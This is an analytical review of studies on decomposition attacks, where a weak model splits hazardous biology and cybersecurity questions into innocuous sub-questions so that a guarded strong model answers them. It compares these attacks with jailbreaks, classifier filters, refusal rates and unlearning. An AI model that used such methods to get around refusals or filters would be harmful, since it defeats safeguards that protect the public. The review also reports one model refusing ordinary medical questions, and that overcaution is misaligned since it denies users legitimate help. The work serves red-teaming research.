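| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP overall | 0.660 | 0.375 |
| WMDP biology | 0.819 | 0.442 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.637 | 0.537 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.562 | 0.299 |
| MMLU | 0.824 | 0.760 |

Decomposition maintained its performance against this model. This appears to be a serious problem for unlearning, because a model that had lost most of its measurable hazardous knowledge still helped the attacker answer hazardous questions.

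But the overall score overstates how much the model forgot. Li and colleagues had left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. Glukhov and colleagues likewise trained the model to forget only biology and cybersecurity, so it kept about three quarters of its above-chance score in chemistry. Chemistry makes up only 11% of WMDP but 38% of the questions in the attack. If those questions are typical of their subjects, the model's accuracy on them fell from about 0.63 to 0.41, a smaller drop than the overall scores suggest.

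The forgetting was also incomplete in biology, where a third of the above-chance score remained. Searching for the best training settings wasn't feasible for such a large model, so the team mostly reused those that Li and colleagues had chosen for Yi-34B. Better settings might have removed more of the hazardous knowledge, and some of the leakage may have come from what remained.

The other possibility, more troubling for providers, is that most of the leakage comes from ordinary background facts, which unlearning is supposed to preserve. Sub-questions often ask for such facts, and the MMLU score suggests that most of this knowledge did survive. In the launch example, the company could train the assistant to forget the name of the launch city, but the assistant could still answer questions about halls, dates and flights. If this explanation is right, more thorough unlearning won't stop most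 of the leakage unless it also removes knowledge that ordinary users need.

Chemistry could have served as a comparison. If the hazardous knowledge itself mattered, leakage from the unlearned model should have fallen in biology and cybersecurity but not in chemistry. If background facts or the weak model's own reasoning mattered more, leakage should not have fallen in any of the three. The published chart of leakage by subject combines all four strong models, so it can't show which of these happened.

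The result makes a low WMDP score seem less reassuring than Li and colleagues assumed, because a model can score close to chance on the final questions and still supply the steps that lead to an answer.

### Where the attack failed

Glukhov and colleagues found many failures, and most seemed to come from poor sub-questions. They describe two common types.

In the first, the sub-question leaves out something the strong model needs. The team's example is the attack on the computer program, in which the weak model asked about the code without including it, and all six replies were useless. Such omissions were common, even though the instructions told the weak model to make each sub-question self-contained and gave it worked examples. They were a particular problem in cybersecurity, where many questions depend on details in the original text, and the team thinks they may partly explain why that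 subject leaked less than biology.

The second type of question asks for a single fact, so it can't be split into sub-questions. In the launch example, the employee couldn't work out the exact number of guests invited by asking about halls and flights, and would have to know the number already or ask for it. When the weak model was given a question like this, its "sub-question" was just the original question without the answer options. The team found more of these single-fact questions in chemistry, which may have lowered the scores there.

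Missing context is a failure of the weak model, whereas single facts are a limit on the method itself. The team expects open models to improve at breaking down tasks, in which case the 2024 scores understate what a later attacker could extract. Better sub-questions won't help with single facts, though, and a filter that recognises the original question can protect the answer. A test's average score therefore depends partly on how many questions of each type it contains.

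### What the answer options give away

In all of these measurements, the attacker also has a list of four answers that is certain to include the right one, which it wouldn't normally have. In the successful biology attack, each of the three sub-questions was about one of the four options. The weak model didn't have to think of possible answers, only to learn enough about the given options to choose one. High leakage on WMDP therefore shows that the strong model helped the attacker choose between answers, which may be easier than helping it find one.

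The options can also reveal the answer directly. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing hazardous text from training data, three language models saw only the answer options for WMDP's biology questions. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If they had been guessing independently, this would have happened on about 20 questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time.

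These clues could raise or lower the measured leakage. If the weak model uses them from the start, its prior is already high, leaving less to leak. But if it starts using them only while working through the options during the attack, its belief rises and the measure counts the gain as leakage from the strong model. *Deep Ignorance* drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868 as a more robust test. Repeating the biology measurements on the flagged questions among those 868 would show how much the clues affect the measured leakage.

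## Did the strong models refuse the questions used in the early tests?

A decomposition attack is useful only if asking directly doesn't work. If the assistant in the launch example told anyone who asked that the launch was in Lisbon, the employee would have no reason to ask about halls and flights. The 1.15 nats leaked through those questions would then be weak evidence about the assistant's safeguards. Brown and colleagues argue that the early measurements on WMDP have this problem.

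They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models with strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP's questions without refusing. They believe most questions in such tests are only related to misuse and don't break providers' rules.

They also compared decomposition with direct questions on WMDP, using GPT-4.1 as the strong model and Mixtral-8x22B as the weak one. Decomposition gave lower accuracy than asking GPT-4.1 directly. This isn't surprising, because the weak model can make mistakes both when it writes the sub-questions and when it combines the answers. The result appears only in a chart, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, and it could differ for other pairs of models.

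Brown and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a poor proxy for misuse. If they are right, the leakage measured on WMDP may be help that the strong model would have given anyway.

### What would asking outright have leaked?

Glukhov and colleagues' results don't show what information the weak model would have gained by passing the original question directly to an unfiltered strong model.

A tester could measure this with the same formula. Let p_dir be the weak model's belief in the correct answer after it reads a direct reply, and p_dec its belief after a decomposition attack. Both start from the same prior, p0, so the extra leakage from decomposition is

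p_dec × ln(p_dec/p0) − p_dir × ln(p_dir/p0).

In the launch example, suppose the assistant answers the direct question and the employee then gives Lisbon a probability of 0.95. The direct reply leaks 1.27 nats, so the extra leakage from decomposition is −0.12. If the assistant refuses instead, the employee's belief stays at 0.25 and the direct reply leaks nothing, so the extra leakage is 1.15, even though the sub-questions and their answers are the same.

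We can roughly guess the missing figure from Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on WMDP, which was 81.9% in biology and 63.7% in chemistry. If the weak model starts with a probability of 0.25 on each answer, then raises the strong model's answer to 0.95 whether or not it is right, direct replies would leak an average of about 1.03 nats in biology and 0.79 in chemistry. The decomposition averages in the 2024 preprint were all lower, at 0.59 to 0.95 in biology and 0.38 to 0.48 in chemistry. The gap is wider if the preprint's scores are in bits.

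This estimate is crude because the questions in the attack may have been harder than average for the strong model, and the weak models didn't always start at 0.25. But it agrees with the accuracy comparison by Brown and colleagues. Both suggest that an attacker with an unfiltered, willing model would probably have done better by asking it the questions directly.

### The reply: filters blocked the direct route

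The attackers in these experiments didn't have an unfiltered model, though. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that domain experts hadn't considered WMDP's questions explicitly dangerous, but reasoned that a provider's defences might be stricter. The strong model's input filters would have blocked all 744 of their questions, so direct leakage was zero and all the measured leakage was extra.

Brown and colleagues criticise the use of WMDP without addressing the filters. The reply seems right for the filtered system that Glukhov and colleagues tested.

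It has a drawback, however. The same classifiers selected the questions and guarded the model, so every selected question was bound to be blocked if asked directly. The classifiers were also much stricter than the Claude models. WMDP has 3,668 questions, so a 0.1% refusal rate would mean fewer than four refusals. If the rate that Brown and colleagues report covers the whole set, each of the two safety-trained Claude models would have answered at least 741 of the 744 flagged questions.

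### A classifier's block is different from a model's refusal

An outside classifier may block a question that the model behind it would answer. The attacker then only has to get a message and its reply past the classifier, and rewording might be enough. If the company in the launch example relied on a filter that blocked any message containing the word "launch", the employee could get the answer by asking where the big event in May was taking place, without splitting up the question.

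Showing that splitting mattered would require comparing it with rewording. PAIR partly provides this comparison because it rewords the original request, but its small query budget may have limited its success. The weak model also passed on single-fact questions almost unchanged. If the filters let such a message through, the experiment counted a lightly reworded direct question as a decomposition.

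A model's own refusal may be harder to avoid by rewording, because the model can respond to a message's meaning as well as its wording. If sub-questions still extract the answer, that is evidence that refusal training doesn't protect the information. The WMDP results can't show this without evidence that the strong models would have refused the questions. Glukhov and colleagues included a Llama model with extra refusal training, but we would need its refusal rate with the filters off to interpret its result.

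| What blocks the direct question | What a gain from sub-questions shows | Comparison needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The strong model is useful to the attacker | Asking outright |
| An outside classifier | Information gets past a filter that checks single messages | Rewording the question |
| The model's own refusal | Refusal training doesn't protect the information | Asking outright and jailbreaking |

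With commercial models, an outsider often can't tell which mechanism is at work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service. They attribute this to the access path rather than the models themselves, mainly because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, which suggests a few fixed templates rather than case-by-case reasoning.

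That evidence is indirect, because a model can learn to refuse in stock phrases and a panel of other language models assigned the codes. But if the interpretation is right, outside filtering now accounts for many real refusals, which makes Glukhov and colleagues' experimental set-up more realistic than it looked in 2024.

### Does the multiple-choice format hide refusals?

The 99.9% figure might exaggerate how willing the models were. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small models all of WMDP, both with the answer options and as open-ended questions. The models almost never refused when they were given the options and told to reply with a single letter. On the open-ended versions, Llama-3.1-8B refused in about 10% of replies (3,713 of 36,680) and Qwen3-8B in 1.3% (375 of 29,344).

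The instruction to reply with only a letter seems to cause the difference. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, adding this instruction cut the probability of a typical refusal's opening word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Listing the options without the instruction didn't have this effect. When given options, Llama was also about as accurate on the questions it usually refused as on the others, so a high WMDP score doesn't indicate whether a model would refuse the same question in conversation.

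Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside the models. In the multiple-choice format, a few middle layers determined Llama's choice of letter. In the open-ended format, the probability of a refusal built up gradually over many layers. When the team disabled the ten components that contributed most to the choice of letter, the probability of a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. The effect is small, and the team didn't find it in Qwen3-8B.

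Suppressing refusals was partly useful to Glukhov and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B was one of their weak models, and the instruction to answer with one letter probably kept its safety training from interfering when they measured its beliefs.

Brown and colleagues used a multiple-choice format for their own, more harmful questions. If they also used it for WMDP, their results may understate how often the Claude models would refuse the WMDP questions in ordinary conversation. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 90% of the more harmful questions despite the format, so multiple choice doesn't stop every model from refusing.

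Most of the objection also holds for the open-ended rates, because Llama still answered about nine times out of ten. Even if all 3,713 refusals had fallen on the 744 questions that the guard classifiers flagged, Llama would have refused those questions only half the time. This is a small model, and the 70-billion-parameter version could refuse at a different rate. A tester could find out by running the flagged questions in open-ended form with the filters off.

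### Do current models refuse?

Published refusal rates on WMDP for the frontier models of 2026 are hard to find, and results on related biology questions vary too much to estimate them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on its text-based tests. Claude Fable 5 refused so often that it ranked last of the four models on every test where its refusal rate was more than negligible. With refused questions excluded, it ranked first. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 215 of which the other three models all answered correctly.

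A model that refuses ordinary medical questions would probably refuse some of WMDP too. But its close relatives might refuse almost none of it.

Models also differ on requests that they are supposed to refuse. In *BioTIER* (2026), a refusal test for biology, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted 22 prompts, while the published percentages imply that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 137. These differences are too large to infer a current model's refusal rate from that of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone who measures leakage on WMDP today needs to measure refusal on the same questions, through the same access route.

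### An early test with refused tasks

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) did report refusals. It measured whether the attacker finished a task, rather than how much the attacker's beliefs changed.

The team used two versions of the attack. In the first, a person divides the task in advance, giving the strong model the difficult but harmless part and the weak model the easy but harmful part. The team applied this to writing code with a deliberate security flaw and to making explicit images. In the second, the weak model writes three harmless tasks related to the forbidden one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples. The team applied this to hacking scripts and to messages meant to turn people against a politician.

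GPT-4 judged whether the code and scripts did what the task required. The team labelled the images by hand, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced them. For the messages, GPT-4 simulated the people reading them. The table gives success rates for some of the combinations.

| Task | Models (weak + strong) | Weak model asked directly | Weak model splits the task alone | Strong model asked directly | Both models together |
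| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B + Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 + DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |

This design includes both comparisons missing from the WMDP results. Asking the strong model directly got the attacker almost nothing. Splitting the task and having the weak model do every part added little and sometimes lowered the success rate. So most of the gain seems to have come from the strong model, and the attacker couldn't have got it by asking for it directly.

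The evidence that the outputs worked is weaker. Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding and hacking tasks, and no security expert checked the results. Some team members struggled to judge correctness without a language model's help. Jones and colleagues reasonably argue that an increase from 3% to 43% is too large for the judge's errors to explain. The increase for hacking scripts was only from 14 to 28 out of 130, so such errors could explain more of it.

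Brown and colleagues also object to this study because later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks it provides. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus refused at least 96% of the hacking tasks. The findings could both be correct, since they concern different models and the objection may cover only a few of the tasks. Jones and colleagues also defined refusal broadly, at least for the flawed code, where they counted any reply without a valid script, so cautious advice without a script would have counted as a refusal.

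The 2024 result is therefore still valid for the Claude 3 models, but the same tasks would be a poor test of a newer model that answers them directly.

### What is a correct answer worth in practice?

An attacker who gets the answer to a question that a strong model refuses may still be unable to use it. In software, a working script can be most of what the attacker wants, but in biology someone still has to do the laboratory work.

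*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

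The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached almost every intermediate step, so the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

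The range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so no outside filter blocked participants' direct questions, although the models' refusal training may still have had some effect. On WMDP, asking directly worked better than decomposition. If that is also true here, splitting up their questions probably wouldn't have helped these novices more. A skilled attacker might gain more from the same models, and a novice might gain more from the much stronger models released since.

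The trial also had a more demanding baseline than the WMDP experiments. Its control group could search the internet for eight weeks, whereas the weak model's prior belief reflects only what it can answer immediately from memory. Some of the information that leaks from a strong model can also be found by searching the web, but IIL still counts it in full. A lack of written information may not have been the main obstacle in the laboratory, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

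## What happens on questions that strong models do refuse?

Testing whether splitting a task gets around a refusal requires questions that a strong model refuses when asked directly. Brown and colleagues generated a set of these, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They also wanted to test stateful defences, which keep track of a user's earlier queries. They then compared direct questions, jailbreaks and decomposition on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

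### Misuse rate and misuse uplift

The *misuse rate* is the share of harmful tasks in a test that a model completes correctly under a given attack. Asking directly counts as one of the attacks. *Misuse uplift* is the misuse rate with the strong model's help, minus the rate the weak model reaches when someone gives it the same tasks directly:

uplift = r_attack − r_weak

Suppose 100 companies are each keeping secret which of four cities will host a launch. An employee working alone names the right city in 25 cases. After questioning the companies' assistants about halls, dates and flights, the employee gets 70 right. The misuse rate is 70%, and the uplift is 70 − 25 = 45 percentage points.

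If the employee had asked every assistant outright and all had refused, the misuse rate would have been 0% and the uplift −25 points. The uplift would be negative because the test scores a refusal as a wrong answer, but the employee would be no worse off, since they could still guess. For the same reason, the gap between asking directly and splitting the question, which is 70 points here, can be much larger than the uplift.

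Like any change in accuracy, uplift ignores confidence, but its gains and losses cancel.

### Finding questions that are both hard and refused

Brown and colleagues set three criteria for each question. It had to be too hard for the weak model, or the strong model would have nothing to add. Safeguarded strong models had to refuse it. Strong models that were willing to answer it had to be capable of doing so, because otherwise a failed attack would provide no evidence about the safeguards.

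Existing tests rarely meet all three requirements. WMDP fails the refusal requirement, as the Claude models showed. Collections of harmful requests tend to be too easy. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, one such collection, most of the models the team tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak. The team also tried starting from difficult maths problems and standard jailbreak requests, but got no question that was both hard and refused.

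They therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same topics, then applied three filters.

| Filter | Questions left |
| --- | --- |
| Three willing strong models (DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) choose the same answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained model (Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet) refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models (Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B) answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 in biology |

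A further 15 questions cover cybersecurity.

It's unclear how many candidate questions the team started with. The main text gives 4,800, but an appendix describes three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500 biology candidates, 7,500 in total. Those rounds yielded 15, 26 and 16 questions, and removing the seven most similar ones left 50, which matches the final count. About 1% of candidates survived either way, but the difference affects how far we can trust the answers, because the willing models agreed on 84% of the candidates if there were 4,800 and only 54% if there were 7,500.

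The last filter removed 96% of the questions that the Claude models refused, because the weak models answered them correctly at least twice in five runs. An attacker might have done reasonably well on those questions without a strong model. BSD deliberately keeps the hard minority, where a strong model could matter most, so its results would overstate the uplift on refused questions in general.

### Asking directly and splitting the question

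Each attack could send the strong model up to twelve messages per question. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote the sub-questions, read the replies, and reasoned step by step before choosing an answer. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, the weak model had to choose a letter immediately.

The table gives misuse rates in per cent on the 50 biology questions. The jailbreak column shows the rate for whichever of four methods did best against each model.

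| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

Decomposition beat direct questions on all seven models, which is the opposite of the result on WMDP. The gain was largest for the two models that answered least when asked directly, and very small for o3-mini, which already answered most of the direct questions. We would expect this pattern if decomposition works mainly by avoiding refusals.

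The Claude models' direct scores are low partly because the team kept only questions that one of them had refused. GPT-5 provides the clearest case, since it was not used to filter the questions and still gave almost no correct answers when asked directly.

Some commercial models answer many of the BSD questions. When asked directly, GPT-4o got 42% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65%. Brown and colleagues write that o3 refused over 90% of the questions, but their table gives it a direct score of 31.3%. A model that refuses over 90% of the questions must get less than 10% right, so the two figures can't describe the same runs.

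The two most guarded models also refused many of the sub-questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% and GPT-5 answered 48.3%. The safeguards therefore still had some effect after the weak model split up the question, but answers to fewer than half of the sub-questions were enough to raise the score considerably. These figures don't show whether the weak model still got something useful from a refused sub-question.

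### Jailbreaks often did as well

Standard decomposition beat all four jailbreaks only on GPT-5, and it scored lower than all four on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with each jailbreak on each model, it scored higher in 13 of 28 cases. Brown and colleagues describe decomposition as often stronger than the best jailbreaks, which is a generous reading of these results for standard decomposition.

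The team also trained the weak model to write better sub-questions. This raised the score on every model except o3-mini, and the trained version beat all the jailbreaks on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5. The claim fits this version better, although it only matched the best jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Picking the best of four jailbreaks for each model gives jailbreaks some advantage, since an attacker might not know in advance which will work. Decomposition's messages are also harder for a classifier to flag, an advantage the misuse rate doesn't measure. But when the test is only whether an attacker can get the answer, BSD shows decomposition clearly ahead on just one of the seven models.

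The GPT-5 result could still be the most important, because GPT-5 was the newest model and, judging by its direct score, the most heavily guarded. If later models resist jailbreaks as well as GPT-5 did, decomposition may become the more effective attack. But one model is little evidence of a trend, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, was among the easiest to jailbreak.

### How much did the strong model add?

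GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 45.3% overstates the attacker's gain. Every question has four options, so someone who asked GPT-5 directly and guessed after each refusal would score about 26%. Qwen2.5-7B's direct score is shown only in a chart and is near chance. If we take it as 25%, the uplift from decomposition is about 20 points for GPT-5 and 17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

If the attack reveals the answer to some questions and leaves the weak model guessing on the rest, GPT-5's 45.3% would mean that the attacker learned the answer to about 27% of the questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure would be about 22%.

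Some of that gain may not come from the strong model. The team also ran the self-answer control, in which the weak model works alone, with four different numbers of sub-questions.

| Sub-questions per question | Misuse rate, Qwen2.5-7B alone |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 27.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% |
| 9 | 33.2% |
| 12 | 30.4% |

With the question split, the weak model scored at most about 8 points above chance. This is much less than in Glukhov and colleagues' early control with open-ended questions, probably because a BSD answer has to be relevant and also match the answer key, and because the team had picked questions that the weak model usually got wrong.

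If we subtract the best control score instead of 25%, the strong model's contribution falls to about 12 points for GPT-5 and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 35 for GPT-4o. So the evidence that the strong model's replies helped is weaker for GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models most relevant to refusals, than for models that refuse less.

The control also guards against selection bias. If a weak model guesses at random on a question, with a 25% chance of being right, it has a 63% chance of being wrong in at least four of five runs. Many such questions will therefore pass the difficulty filter. The model will get only about 12% of them right in the filtering runs, but its score will return to 25% on average when it is run again, even without help. Using the filtering runs as the baseline would therefore show an uplift of over 12 points from luck alone. A fresh run of the control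 is a safer baseline because it doesn't have this bias.

### What fifty questions can establish

The published margins of error for decomposition are between 2.0 and 2.5 points. These look too small. If there are some questions that an attack always solves and others that it never solves, the standard error for a misuse rate near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The team ran each attack five times where this was applicable, which helps only if the results vary from run to run. Even if all 250 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points. The published margins presumably reflect variation between runs on the same 50 questions. They don't account for the fact that a different 50 questions might have been easier or harder.

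A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so GPT-5's true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from about 31% to 59%. That is still far above its 1.3% on direct questions, and almost certainly above chance. Decomposition's lead over the best jailbreak on GPT-5 is also too large to be explained by sampling error. On four of the other models, the gap between decomposition and the best jailbreak is about 5 points or less, which could easily be sampling error. So could o3-mini's 4-point gain over direct questions.

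The published averages aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5 contributed more than chance would explain. The difference between GPT-5 and the self-answer control is 12 points using the control's best score and 15 using its score with twelve sub-questions. The standard error of such a difference could be anywhere from 4 to 10 points, depending on how much the results vary between runs. Both attacks used the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could narrow this range.

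The cybersecurity results are even less certain because there were only 15 questions, so the standard error of a result near 50% could be 13 points. Brown and colleagues found only modest uplift on these questions. They attribute this partly to lower refusal rates, which left fewer refusals for decomposition to get around.

### The answer key came from other models

Brown and colleagues treat an answer to a BSD question as correct if DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it. Three models from different companies probably wouldn't make the same mistake by chance, but they were trained on much of the same public text, so they might share errors that come from it.

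The difficulty filter makes this problem worse. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of the 1,227 refused questions had a wrong answer key and that the weak models knew the true answer to 10 of them. The weak models would be marked wrong on those 10 every time, so all 10 would pass the filter. The error rate would rise from 2.4% before filtering to at least 20% in the final 50. Any filter that keeps questions on which weak and strong models disagree will tend to keep the ones the strong models got wrong.

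If the strong model's replies to such a question led the weak model to replace a correct answer with the shared mistake, the test would still count one more harmful task completed, even though a real attacker would be further from the goal.

The team offers some evidence that the questions measure real ability. They tested ten models with low refusal rates and compared BSD scores with a general measure of biology performance based on several other tests. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the biology part of WMDP. If most of the answers in the key were wrong at random, models that are better at biology wouldn't score higher. However, strong models wrote the key, and models of similar strength may make the same mistakes, so some of the correlation could come from shared mistakes rather than ability.

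Another result raises doubts about the answer key's stability. The team kept only questions on which Qwen3 agreed with the key, but Qwen3-235B scored 73% when they later tested it directly. If this is the same model, it refused or contradicted its earlier answers on about a quarter of the questions. Domain experts could remove most of this uncertainty by checking 50 questions, which they could do fairly quickly.

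On WMDP, a model can sometimes find the right option from clues such as its length. The difficulty filter probably removed any BSD questions with such clues, because the weak models would have found them easy too. Seeing the options still gives the attacker an advantage, though.

### Did GPT-4.1 refuse?

In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues used Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one, and varied the number of sub-questions. Accuracy on BSD rose steadily with more sub-questions, but not when Mixtral answered them itself. The team presents this as the "refusal setting", in contrast to WMDP.

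But GPT-4.1 was also one of the three models used to select the questions in BSD, which includes only questions that GPT-4.1 answered. It also wrote the questions, and the team remarks on how readily it complied. Because its answers became part of the key, it would presumably score close to 100% if asked the questions directly.

The team reports no refusal rate for GPT-4.1 on BSD, and the model isn't among the seven in the main comparison. They therefore appear to have assumed that it refuses rather than observed it. In practice, an attacker with access to GPT-4.1 could have asked it the original questions, and splitting them would have been the worse option, as on WMDP.

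The experiment is still useful because the contrast between the two lines on the chart suggests that the gain came from the strong model's replies and not just from the extra thinking involved in splitting a question. But the experiment can't show that splitting gets past a refusal. The results for GPT-5 and the Claude models are the relevant evidence for that.

### Better weak models gain less

Uplift depends on both models. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B, using six sub-questions per question. The scores below are the share of questions answered correctly.

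| Weak model | Alone, asked directly | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

With GPT-5's help, all four finished between 0.71 and 0.78, while Qwen2.5-7B finished at 0.45. The helper was the same each time, so the difference must come from how well the weak models asked questions, combined the answers and used what they already knew. Most of the variation in uplift comes from the starting scores. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5 because it could already do as well alone.

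Llama-3.1-405B shows the largest uplift, but it isn't the least knowledgeable of the four models. Its direct score was low partly because it refused some questions. If it refused half of them and got 68% of the others right, it would score the observed 0.34. In that case, an attacker might get most of the way to 0.71 by having Llama answer its own sub-questions, which it would be less likely to refuse, and GPT-5 would account for only the last few points. The published results include no self-answer control for these four models, so we can't tell how much of the 0.37 uplift came from GPT-5 and how much from avoiding Llama's own refusals. The same uncertainty applies to Kimi K2's uplift.

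The team defines a weak model as one that complies with harmful requests. Llama and Kimi K2 didn't fully meet that definition. The two Qwen models come closer, and their uplift was between 0.00 and 0.20. The standard errors are 0.04 to 0.06 even on the team's narrow estimate, so the gains with GPT-5 are hard to distinguish from zero for one Qwen model and only suggestive for the other.

The direct scores also weaken the claim that the questions are too hard for open models. The questions were too hard for the two models in the filter, but Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as the weak model in the main test, got 68% right by itself. Qwen2.5-7B scored lower even with help from GPT-5, o3 or either Claude model. An attacker who could run the larger model would have had no reason to use the attack in the main table.

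Brown and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They suggest that a small model can stand in for a person without expertise, in which case its low starting score is appropriate. They also point out that an attacker could benefit from a provider's faster hardware or better tools even if both sides had the same model. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither justifies the size of the measured uplift. A person without expertise can also download or rent a large open model, and BSD doesn't measure speed or tools.

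### How far behind are open models?

The practical question is therefore how much better the guarded commercial models are than the best model an attacker can run without safeguards. Brown and colleagues assumed that open models trail commercial ones by at least six months, but noted that the gap was closing.

More recent estimates are shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. It first estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months and 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

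With a lag this short, the main BSD comparison looks unrepresentative, because Qwen2.5-7B wasn't one of the best open models even when GPT-5 came out. The larger open models are a better guide to what a well-equipped attacker would gain, and their uplift was smaller where they didn't refuse. The index also suggests that, if GPT-5.5 was near the frontier in early 2026, the best open models were by then about as capable as GPT-5. Someone who already had one of those models would gain little from GPT-5's help.

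Uplift may not have disappeared, because an average over many tests can hide larger gaps in particular subjects. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months. BSD found the least uplift in cybersecurity, but it may now be a subject where closed models have a longer lead, and stricter refusals there could make decomposition more useful than it was in 2025. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so an attacker limited to a laptop would have to use a model closer to Qwen2.5-7B.

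A four-month lag can matter, too. If a new closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can, decomposition may give an attacker early access to that capability. The lag limits how long the advantage lasts.

### From accuracy to leakage

All the BSD results are accuracies. Brown and colleagues don't report IIL for their questions, and it can't be calculated from the published figures.

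Two simple cases show why. In both, the weak model ends up with 45.3% of the answers right, as it did with GPT-5.

- The weak model starts at 0.25 on every question. The attack raises the correct answer to 1 on 27% of the questions and changes nothing on the rest, where the model guesses. The mean IIL is 0.38 nats.
- The weak model starts out confidently wrong, with 0.02 on the correct answer to every question. The attack raises this to 0.98 on 45.3% of the questions and changes nothing on the rest. The mean IIL is 1.73 nats.

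The second case is probably an exaggeration, but BSD partly resembles it. The difficulty filter selects questions that the weak models repeatedly got wrong, which favours questions where they assign high probability to a wrong answer. Such questions can produce very high scores, so the mean IIL on BSD might exceed the 0.38 to 0.95 in the WMDP preprint even if the attack revealed fewer answers. A fair comparison would need to match the two sets on the weak model's prior over answers.

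The measurement would be fairly easy because IIL needs probabilities only from the weak model and a self-answer control could supply the baseline. Access to the questions is restricted, but researchers can apply for it.

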